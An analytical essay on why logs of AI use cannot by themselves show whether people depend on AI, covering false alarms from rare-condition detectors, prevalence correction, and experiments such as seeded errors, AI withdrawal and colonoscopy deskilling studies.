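Courtesy may cause similar mistakes. Speakers of some languages routinely use respectful titles and humble words for themselves, so a model could mistake a polite user for a submissive one. The validation of Opus's ratings covered only English, so nobody would have noticed this.

Users may also mean what they say but not act on it. In one group of moderate cases, users told Claude that it knew more than they did and that its decisions were orders. Many of them also corrected its errors or rejected some of its advice. Researchers who looked only at the phrases would classify these users as deferring, but the corrections show that the users were still judging the content of at least some answers.

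The researchers report that conversations with more authority projection also had more potential for distortion. But the two ratings are not independent, because Opus made both from the same transcript and their definitions overlap. "I trust your judgment more than mine" is a sign of severe potential for distorted value judgements, while "I trust your judgment over mine" is a sign of authority projection. A user who writes either sentence is likely to raise both ratings, so some association would appear even if expressions of trust had no effect on what people came to believe.

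Asking "Are you sure?" can be a sign of either critical thinking or dependence. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs give it as an example of pushing back, which usually lowers the rating. But in a group of conversations with moderate dependency, users asked it repeatedly, got the same answer each time and still could not stop. A user who asks once may be making a weak attempt to verify the answer, but by the tenth time they probably want comfort more than information. A program that only counted the phrase would therefore rate these anxious users as the most critical.

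### Eleven visible behaviours

Researchers can also look for signs of good judgement. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) does this using a list of 24 behaviours that its authors regard as safe and effective ways of working with AI. Only 11 can appear in a conversation. The other 13, such as being honest with other people about the AI's part in a piece of work, happen elsewhere.

Another Claude model checked 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, for each of the 11 behaviours. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. The index calls this "iteration and refinement". Users who did this were 5.6 times as likely as other users to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

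Anthropic advises people to treat the first reply as a starting point, and hopes to find out whether encouraging this leads to more critical evaluation. The figures can't show whether it does, because a longer conversation gives every behaviour more chances to occur. Suppose each message from a user has a 2% chance of questioning the AI's reasoning. The chance that at least one message does so is 6% in a conversation with three messages and 26% in one with 15. The longer conversation is more than four times as likely to count as critical, even though the user's habits are the same.

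In 12.3% of the sampled conversations, Claude produced something, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. These conversations show a pattern that length doesn't easily explain.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced something (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating and refining | +9.7 |
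| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

These users gave more instructions and refined the work more often, yet they questioned it less. One explanation is that a polished result looks finished, so people stop looking for faults, which would be a form of misplaced trust. But Anthropic suggests that accuracy may also matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of a web page, or that users may test the result outside the conversation, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. Running code and finding that it works is a better check than asking Claude to explain its reasoning, but only asking would count as critical.

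Users often seem to check an AI's work outside the conversation. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy how they judge whether Claude is right, most of the checking they described relied on outside sources such as documents, tests, other people or another AI. These participants wanted to learn to use Claude well and were reporting their own habits, so they probably check more than most users, or remember checking more. Still, if their kind of checking is at all typical, an index based on transcripts will miss much of it. Such an index directly measures visible questioning, so a low score doesn't establish that a user accepted the work on trust.

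### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer, can leave a record closer to a decision about whether to accept the AI's actions. Many ask for permission before they act, and the programmer can approve each action, refuse it, or let the agent carry on without asking. The programmer can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic says its early analysis of Claude Code, its own coding agent, found behaviour consistent with that on the Claude website, but it wants more research before relying on this because the users and the tool are very different. Anthropic's list of 11 behaviours doesn't include approvals or interruptions.

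Automatic approval and interruption are acts of reliance or control, and researchers still have to infer the trust or distrust behind them. For example, two programmers, Priya and Tom, might each have an agent that attempts 100 actions. Priya lets hers work without asking, watches the screen and interrupts it five times. Tom has his agent ask before every action, reads each request, approves 95 and refuses five. Both supervise closely and stop five actions. Yet Priya would seem to trust her agent more than Tom trusts his if researchers compared approval settings, and less if they compared interruptions. Tom has no need to interrupt because he can refuse an action before it begins.

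Interruption rates are therefore comparable only when approval settings are similar, whether between people or for one person over time. If Tom switches to automatic approval next month and begins to interrupt, he may be checking the work in progress instead of approving each request, without trusting the system any less.

The harm a mistake could do also matters, as it did for the bookkeeper with her tax question. Letting the agent run freely requires little trust if Priya is working on a disposable copy of the program, but the same setting would be much stronger evidence of trust if the agent could delete a customer database. A log of approvals is more useful when it also records whether the programmer later undid each action and what damage the action could have done.

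The third programmer, Marek, also has his agent ask before every action. He approves all 100 requests without reading them, each within a second. If we count the actions a human approved, Marek scores higher than Tom, and Priya scores zero.

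## Why can the same behaviour come from different relationships?

Suppose Tom's agent makes no mistakes one day. He reads each of its 100 requests, finds nothing wrong and approves them all. His log then shows the same number of approvals as Marek's, although Marek doesn't judge the agent's work. The timing of the approvals might still distinguish them, since Marek takes only a second over each request. But if Marek answered emails between clicks, the gaps in his log would look like time spent reading.

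### What the record omits

The record of the question about the two medicines contains the question, the correct answer and the time. Ruth, Daniel, Ines or Karl could have left it. To work out which of them did, a researcher would need facts like these:

| Missing fact | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Prior agreement | Ruth already believed the answer, so it changed nothing. |
| Checking elsewhere | Daniel read the leaflet. |
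| Grounds for confidence | Ines has evidence that the assistant is reliable on such questions, and Karl has none. |
| Stakes | Karl may have thought that a mistake would do him little harm. |
| Time pressure | Daniel might have skipped the leaflet if he had had a train to catch. |
| Motivation | Ruth may have asked only to see whether the assistant would get it right. |
| Other sessions | Karl may have put the same question to three other chatbots that evening. |

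Liu and colleagues warn that haste, low motivation or inexperience can look like overreliance. They also suggest that people making high-stakes decisions may defer to an AI to protect themselves from blame. For example, a doctor might accept a diagnosis she doubts because, if she turned out to be wrong, overruling the system would be harder to defend than following it. She would be relying on the system even though she doesn't trust it and could manage without it.

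A record can still be evidence for one relationship over another, to the extent that the first produces it more often. If people like Karl often wrote "I have nobody else to ask" and people like Ines never did, that sentence would be strong evidence that the user was like Karl rather than Ines. The question about the medicines, on its own, may be about equally likely from all four. Suppose a survey found that, of every 100 people who ask it, 10 are like Ruth, 30 like Daniel, 20 like Ines and 40 like Karl. A researcher who then found the question in a log could estimate a 40% chance that the user was like Karl, but that estimate would come entirely from the survey.

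Some researchers use a term that hides the inference from behaviour to trust. Raees and Papangelis describe a distinction between "perceived" trust, which people report, and "demonstrated" trust, which researchers infer from behaviour such as agreeing with the AI. If we count Karl swallowing the tablets as demonstrated trust, we assume the trust that the record was supposed to establish.

A more detailed log could show what users looked at before they accepted an answer, but not whether it gave them good reason to accept it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI advised people on used-car prices using photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed its advice more often when they could see that its separate assessments of the two agreed, but the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants who looked at the assessments before accepting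 the advice behaved as a careful buyer would, but the agreement they saw did not make the advice more likely to be right.

An answer key would not identify the relationship either. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls the usual test, which compares each decision with the answer key, "outcome-graded". It contrasts this with a "strategy-graded" test, which people pass if they defer when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. Ines and Karl would both have failed the first test if the assistant had been wrong about the medicines, and both would pass the second if it is generally better than either of them at such questions. Neither test distinguishes Ines from Karl, because neither measures what each had reason to believe about the assistant.

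### Acceptance rates when the AI is usually right

A long record might seem to solve the problem, because a careful user will eventually reject something. How long that takes depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and *k* the share of wrong answers that the user catches and rejects. The user then rejects a share (1 − *p*)*k* of all answers and accepts the rest:

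acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)*k*

Someone who never checks has a *k* of 0 and accepts every answer. A careful user who catches 90% of errors, with an AI that is right 98% of the time, rejects 1.8% of its answers (0.02 × 0.9) and accepts 98.2%. The chance that this user accepts *n* answers in a row is 0.982ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 165. An observer would therefore have to watch 165 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the careful user reject even one.

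The same calculation for other levels of accuracy shows how quickly the difference shrinks. The last column covers the case where half of all users are careful in this way, half accept everything, and the observer has just watched someone accept 50 answers in a row.

| AI's accuracy | Careful user accepts | Answers needed for a 95% chance of one rejection | Chance that a user with 50 straight acceptances never checks |
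|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 16 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 91% | 32 | 99% |
| 98% | 98.2% | 165 | 71% |
| 99.8% | 99.82% | 1,663 | 52% |

With the least accurate AI, 50 acceptances almost prove that the user isn't checking, but with the most accurate one, they barely raise the observer's initial 50% estimate. So as AI systems become more accurate, acceptance is weaker evidence of whether users are checking.

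The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. If an AI makes nearly all its mistakes about Dutch tax law, someone who checks every answer but never asks about that subject could still accept thousands of answers. Someone who asks only about Dutch tax law might soon reject several.

It also assumes that the careful user never rejects a right answer. If she wrongly rejected 1% of right answers as well, the observer would need only 107 answers, but would be identifying her by her mistakes. Rejections are weak evidence of care anyway. If Marek heard that his employer was counting refusals, he could refuse 2% of requests at random, still without reading them. His acceptance rate would be almost the same as the careful user's, but he would let through 98% of the errors, compared with her 10%.

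Finally, the table keeps *k* at 0.9 however accurate the AI becomes, but *k* may fall as accuracy rises. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught fewer of a system's failures when it was more reliable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that chatbots' errors also become harder to detect as AI improves, because the answers become more convincing. If the careful user caught only half the errors of an AI that was 99.8% accurate, the observer would need 2,995 answers instead of 1,663.

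Checking less often as a system improves can also be sensible, as it was for the bookkeeper deciding whether to look up a tax rule. By the usual definition, monitoring is complacent only if it falls below the rate the situation calls for and leads to failures. An observer who saw a user check less often would need to know that rate before criticising her.

A user's responses to wrong answers provide almost all the evidence of how careful they are. An observer who knew which answers were wrong would need to see the user's responses to only two of them, because the careful user would accept both just 1% of the time. In ordinary use nobody marks the wrong answers, so experimenters insert wrong answers themselves.

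### False alarms when dependence is rare

Suppose somebody nevertheless built a detector of dependence that worked well. It flags 90% of the users who are dependent (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of those who aren't (its specificity). The sensor and chat studies described earlier reported accuracies between 68% and 83%, so this would be a clear improvement. Whether its alarms are usually right still depends on how many users are dependent. Here is what would happen with 100,000 users:

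| | If 1% are dependent | If 0.1% are dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong alarms | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 2% |

Medical statisticians call the last row the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of people who have the condition:

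share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The wrong alarms outnumber the right ones because what the detector looks for is rare, as in Parasuraman and Riley's example of an alarm for rare faults. For half of the alarms to be right at a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 other users, a specificity of about 99.9%.

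Companies that search for rare problems already face this difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warned that small differences in measuring such rare events can change its figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. *Who's in Charge?* quotes a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. If 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, were attached in this way, a detector with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 40 million others.

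Needing an AI in order to know something is different from being emotionally attached to it, and may be much more common. If 20% of the students in a class could not do the work without AI, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector might therefore be useful to a teacher even though it would be useless to a company screening all its users. But it would need to keep its 90% sensitivity in that class, and it probably wouldn't if many of the students were like Nora, who can no longer read a regression table and has never said so.

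### What wrong alarms cost users

The harm done by a wrong alarm depends on what follows it. If the system made every flagged user work through a ten-minute exercise without AI, the 4,950 people wrongly flagged would lose 825 hours in total. An alarm that reached an employer could do more lasting harm. Omar's manager might hold it against him at his next appraisal, but even if 1% of staff were dependent, about 85% of those flagged would not be.

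A person who is wrongly flagged may have to give up more privacy to correct the mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced that ChatGPT would apply extra safeguards to accounts it estimated to belong to someone under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had misclassified some adults. They could restore their accounts through Persona, an outside company that might ask for an official identity document or a video selfie. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. Even so, these adults had to choose between handing over personal details and using a version meant for teenagers.

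Those adults could at least prove their age with a document, but no document shows that someone isn't dependent on AI. Ruth would have to demonstrate what she knows about medicines, and Ines would have to explain why she trusts the assistant, perhaps by revealing what she had asked it about her health.

Detection also intrudes on people it never flags, because the system has to examine their conversations to clear them. If 1% of users are dependent, the detector misses 100 of the 1,000 dependent users, and their employers may take the lack of a flag as evidence that they can manage without AI.

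### Combining signals over time

A designer could reply that no sensible system would act on a single alarm. In the example where 1% of users are dependent, suppose the system intervenes only when a second signal, recorded a month later and with the same sensitivity and specificity, also suggests dependence. The first signal flagged 900 dependent users and 4,950 others. The second flags 810 of those dependent users and about 248 of the others. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 15% to 77%, although the system now misses 190 dependent users instead of 100. A third such signal would raise the share to 98%.

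This is a strong reply, but it depends on the two signals making mistakes for different reasons. Someone who pastes whole questions into the chat because she types slowly will still do so next month. If, for reasons like this, the second signal wrongly flagged half of the people the first had wrongly flagged, 2,475 false alarms would remain, and only 25% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A different kind of signal, such as how people behave during an outage, would probably help more than repeating the same one.

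OpenAI has reported some success in combining evidence across conversations, though for a different problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of possible suicide, self-harm or violence from one conversation to the next. In the company's own multi-conversation tests, the updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

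These results show that a warning sign can be clearer in several conversations than in one. They don't give the share of users the system wrongly treats as at risk, because the high-risk tests used conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations. People in danger may also reveal it in words, but users have no reason to mention most of the seven facts missing from the record of the medicines question. A longer record adds those facts only if something reveals them. If Ines and Karl ask the same kinds of question for a year and the assistant answers them all correctly, their records could still match. The records would start to differ if the assistant began making mistakes that Ines had learned to watch for.

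Following people over time also weakens their privacy, which *Who's in Charge?* protected by examining each conversation separately. OpenAI restricts its notes to serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited period. A detector of ordinary dependence on AI for knowledge would need to keep records for longer, and for a less urgent purpose.

The designer can also reduce the time lost to wrong alarms by using soft triggers like those Liu and colleagues propose. If an alarm only highlights the numbers in a pasted paragraph, and this takes each user two seconds, the 4,950 wrong alarms waste less than three hours in total instead of 825. The designer might then reasonably consider dropping the detector and highlighting the numbers for everyone, which would spare users the monitoring.

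### Correcting the total

A university deciding how much to spend on teaching students to work without AI needs to know roughly how many of them are dependent on it, not which ones. A detector that is wrong about most of the students it flags can still help estimate that number, provided its error rates are known.

The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening for disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of alarms. A detector flags some people who have the condition and some who don't, so

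share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 1% dependent, the detector flags 5,850 of 100,000 users, or 5.85%. The correction gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. This matches the true rate even though 85% of the alarms are wrong, and calculating it doesn't require keeping a list of names. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers, so researchers could also use it when a model rates conversations for dependence.

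The accuracy of the result depends on the error rates used to calculate it, and for a rare condition, a small error in the specificity changes the result greatly. If the true specificity were 94.5% instead of 95%, the same 5.85% would mean a prevalence of 0.4%. At 95.5% it would mean 1.6%. At 94% the formula gives −0.2%, which is impossible and shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the population. Even after testing the detector on 1,900 people known not to be dependent, a researcher would still be uncertain about its specificity by about one percentage point either way.

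Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with a much smaller test. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

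The correction fails if the detector is equally likely to flag dependent and non-dependent people, because sensitivity plus specificity then equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. The closer a detector is to this point, the more small errors in the inputs distort the result.

Correcting for a detector's errors can also mislead when its error rates differ between groups. Suppose that 1% of users are dependent in each of two countries, but the detector mistakes polite forms of address in one country's language for submission, which lowers its specificity there to 93%, compared with 95% elsewhere. It would flag 7.83% of users in that country. A researcher who corrected this figure using the 95% specificity would estimate that 3.3% were dependent, and might conclude that dependence was more than three times as common there. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,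 found a real case in which a language model marked the biology answers of two other models and had different error rates for each. Correcting both scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes two further ways the correction can fail. In one batch the monitor flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the rate. The monitor's known sensitivity, about 20%, was also for patterns of failure, but the formula needed the sensitivity for single turns of conversation. Someone estimating dependence could easily make the same mistake by testing a detector on conversations and using its error rates to correct a count of people.

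To use the correction, researchers need a group of users whose dependence they have established without the detector. If they identified that group by reading transcripts, they would include people who talk about their dependence and miss those like Nora. The sensitivity measured on that group would be too high, so the corrected figure would be too low.

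## Which tests could tell dependence apart from sensible use?

To say that Nora depends on the AI is to make a claim about what would happen if it were absent or wrong. Her record covers only times when it was available and, as far as anyone noticed, right, so researchers have to change the situation to test the claim. They can take the AI away, for example by giving Nora a regression table to read without it. They can also record people's answers before showing them the AI's output, put mistakes into that output, or follow the same people for long enough to see what changes.

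Here is what the first three tests would show about the four people with the tablets, if the seeded error were a false "no" and Ines had a pharmacist's phone number.

| Test | Ruth | Daniel | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | "Yes", with a reason | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, or guesses |
| Seeded error | Catches it | Catches it in the leaflet | Misses it | Misses it |
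| AI withdrawn, other sources allowed | Answers from memory | Reads the leaflet | Rings the pharmacist | Is stuck |
| AI withdrawn, no other sources | Answers from memory | Is stuck | Is stuck | Is stuck |

Karl is the only one who depends on the assistant, and only the third row shows a difference between him and the others. If the researchers also took away the leaflet and the phone, Daniel and Ines would look just as dependent as he does.

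### Recording an initial answer

An initial answer rules out prior agreement. If Ruth writes "yes" before the assistant does, nobody can credit the assistant with her belief.

The initial answer is a poor measure of what people can do alone, because someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming has little reason to try hard. Omar might give the first answer that occurs to him and save his effort for the final decision. The test is also slow, since 100 initial answers at 30 seconds each would take him 50 minutes.

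Answering first can also make people rely on the advice less. An experimenter can measure this effect by asking for initial answers on a random half of the cases. If Omar's final answer matches the AI's on 91% of the claims where he answered first and on 97% of the others, answering first probably made him rely on the AI less.

### Seeding errors

Deliberately adding an error to the AI's output tests whether someone accepts its answers only because they are right. Tom, who uses the AI sensibly, and Marek, who depends on it, can both approve 100 sound requests, but Tom should stop a harmful request that Marek would approve.

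Missing an error is harder to interpret. Ines and Karl both miss the false "no", though only Ines has good reason to listen to the assistant. Researchers could try to tell them apart by attaching a warning to half of the errors, such as a note that the assistant found no source for its answer. Ines should hesitate when she sees the warning, because her confidence rests on knowing when the assistant is reliable. Someone who accepts whatever appears would miss the errors with or without a warning.

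Researchers should also vary what it takes to catch a mistake. Omar could spot an impossible date from general knowledge, but he would need the policy document to spot an invented exclusion. If he catches only impossible dates, he is reading the recommendations without checking them against the policy.

The main drawback of seeding errors is that they could harm people, so researchers need consent and have to correct each error before anyone acts on it. But people who have agreed to receive false answers will probably check more than usual. Seeding also makes the AI less reliable. If it is normally wrong twice in 100 answers, two seeded errors per 100 double its error rate, and at that rate researchers need 250 answers from each person to observe five seeded errors. Adding them more often would be quicker, but users who noticed would have good reason to trust the AI less.

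### Withdrawing the AI

When people do worse without an AI, the drop may mean only that the AI was helping. Whether it means anything more depends on what their performance is compared with.

| Unaided performance is worse than | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The same person's performance with the AI | The AI was helping |
| Similar people's performance after learning without AI | The person learned less |
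| The same person's unaided performance before using AI | The person has lost a skill, or is making less effort |
| The standard the task requires, with other sources allowed | The person depends on the AI for this task |

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) illustrates the first row. In a seven-day laboratory experiment, 61 university students were assigned to do creative tasks alone or with ChatGPT, with a follow-up a month later without it. Creativity reverted once ChatGPT was gone, but that doesn't necessarily mean the students had lost any ability of their own. Their ideas remained similar to one another, however, so the AI did have a lasting effect.

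Shen and Tamkin (2026) made the second comparison in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete code, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

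According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap that large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15% than 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all its members finished the second task and four of the 26 others ran out of time. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned by fixing them.

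Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group working, so they could compare patterns of use with later scores. Anyone validating a detector would have to make the same comparison.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
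| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The first and fourth patterns differ almost only in the follow-up questions, yet their scores are 47 points apart. A detector that counted pasted code would group these six people together. People who kept asking the AI to check things scored lowest, which is further evidence that going back to the AI can be a poor way to verify something. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning new libraries anyway.

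The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how long the difference lasts. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) addresses this with a delayed test. It randomly allowed or forbade AI while students were learning, tested them in the same session, and tested them again without AI about a week later.

Another learning experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, studied high-school mathematics students. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on training mathematics teachers, summarises the results. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice but worse afterwards without it. A version with safeguards designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. Good work done with an AI is therefore weak evidence of learning, and the effect of access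 depends on what the AI will do for the student.

Withdrawal is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did despite a stricter warning. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. A test that only asks people to manage without AI may fail to detect dependence, because those who can't manage have the most reason to cheat.

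### Four days without AI, and unplanned outages

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people doing their ordinary work without language models. Ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, agreed to stop using the models for four working days. They wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave an interview afterwards.

Some participants turned to search engines and found it tiring to think up keywords. Others asked people for help, and two found this more useful than asking an AI. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor and put off other tasks until the study was over. A developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had adapted their work to the AI rather than lost skill.

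The diaries can't settle that, because the researchers did not measure how well anyone worked. They do show how people can get through a short withdrawal without revealing what they are able to do, since someone who postpones a task may be incapable of it or may prefer to wait. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A withdrawal test that relies on volunteers can therefore miss dependent people.

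An outage takes the AI away from everyone, not just people who would volunteer for a study, and nobody can postpone work in anticipation of it. Oh and colleagues mention a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that interrupted ChatGPT and drew press coverage of how much workers relied on it. Researchers could compare the quality of work due during such an outage with that of work due the day before. The outage would have to last long enough to affect the work, and researchers would need to know who had switched to another AI. They would also need workplace records, because the provider's logs would not show what people did while the service was down.

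### Following the same people over time

An earlier measurement of the same person can help distinguish a lost skill from one the person never had. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used hospital records to look for such a loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

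The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, and its cause is even less certain. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take nearly twice as many other patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas,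 the rates with and without the AI would both have been lower.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They were still using the AI on other days, and may have searched less carefully without it. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that once a tool takes over a task, doctors practise it less and give their attention to other tasks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

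A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar AI system, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
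|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of more than two, so they don't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

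Other evidence is just as unsettled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in Budzyń's study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

Long studies are expensive, people drop out, and the AI may change before the results arrive. Repeated tests also give people practice, and people may take more care over their unaided work if they know someone is measuring it. Field records avoid some of these problems but leave the cause uncertain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) identifies a style of practice consistent with AI use and cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that AI use can reduce learning. But the two studies observed different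 people, so they don't show that anyone with this style of practice learned less.

### Skill loss and dependence

In these studies, it can be hard to tell apart never learning a skill, losing one, and being unable to judge an answer. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had no knowledge of Trio to lose. The Polish doctors may have lost some of their ability to find growths, but they could presumably still judge whether a spot marked by the AI was a growth. Karl has lost no skill, but he can't judge the answer about his medicines.

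People can still judge work that they can no longer do themselves. Nora may be unable to run a regression herself but still notice that a result implies grain prices tripled overnight. Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions on debugging, reading code and concepts because people need these skills to supervise an AI. But a seeded error is needed to test whether someone applies that knowledge and catches mistakes while working with the AI.

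A person can also lose a skill without becoming dependent in the sense used here. If Nora can no longer read regression tables but has a colleague who reads them for her when the AI is down, she doesn't need the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* makes a related distinction between overreliance and overdependence, each of which can occur without the other. Overreliance is a failure of judgement in a particular case, while overdependence is a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning.

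### If the AI is always available

Poorer performance without a tool does not necessarily matter if the tool stays available. Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. The paper on overreliance describes this kind of loss as less concerning because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. One of Oh's participants reasoned similarly that, as a researcher rather than a developer, she would probably never have to write code entirely without AI.

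Her argument is reasonable if she can test the code or have someone check it, and if a day's delay does no harm. It would be weaker in a hospital, where some patients can't wait. An AI that is unavailable 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Outages are too common to ignore. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold between the GPT-3.5 period and the arrival of GPT-4, as use grew. The argument also fails for students who are trying to learn the skill.

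Keeping an AI system constantly available doesn't protect users from its wrong answers. Van de Sande and colleagues say that shifting skills to AI becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve what people need if the system is "absent, degraded, or misleading". A user who fails only the withdrawal test may be safe as long as the AI stays online, but a user who misses seeded errors is at risk even when the AI is working normally, unless someone else catches the mistakes.

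### A combined design

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. An employer could use such sessions to find out which signs in ordinary behaviour predict dependence. Suppose Omar's company has 600 people who assess claims with an AI. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Invite a random sample of users, or all 600, and record how many decline and why.
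2. Measure how well they assess claims without AI, preferably before they first use it.
3. Record their ordinary behaviour for a month, having decided in advance which signs to examine, such as opening the policy document, pasting text unchanged or asking the AI to check itself.
4. With their consent, seed a few errors over the following months, and correct each one before a customer receives a decision.
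5. Withdraw the AI for a day or two without announcing the dates. Leave every other source available, and set work that people can't postpone.
6. Use half of the participants to find the signs that predict the results, and the other half to test those predictions.

The month of recording comes before the seeded errors so that the warning about them can't affect the behaviour under study. Comparing people's checking before and after the warning would also show how much the warning changed their behaviour.

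The company would have to define dependence before looking at the results, for example as getting fewer than 70% of claims right without AI. A short test would misclassify many people. Someone who gets 80% of claims right in the long run has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70% on a test of 20 claims. If 60 of the 600 people were dependent and the other 540 all had this level of skill, about 47 of the 540 would fail by bad luck. On a test of 100 claims, fewer than 1% of the 540 would fail.

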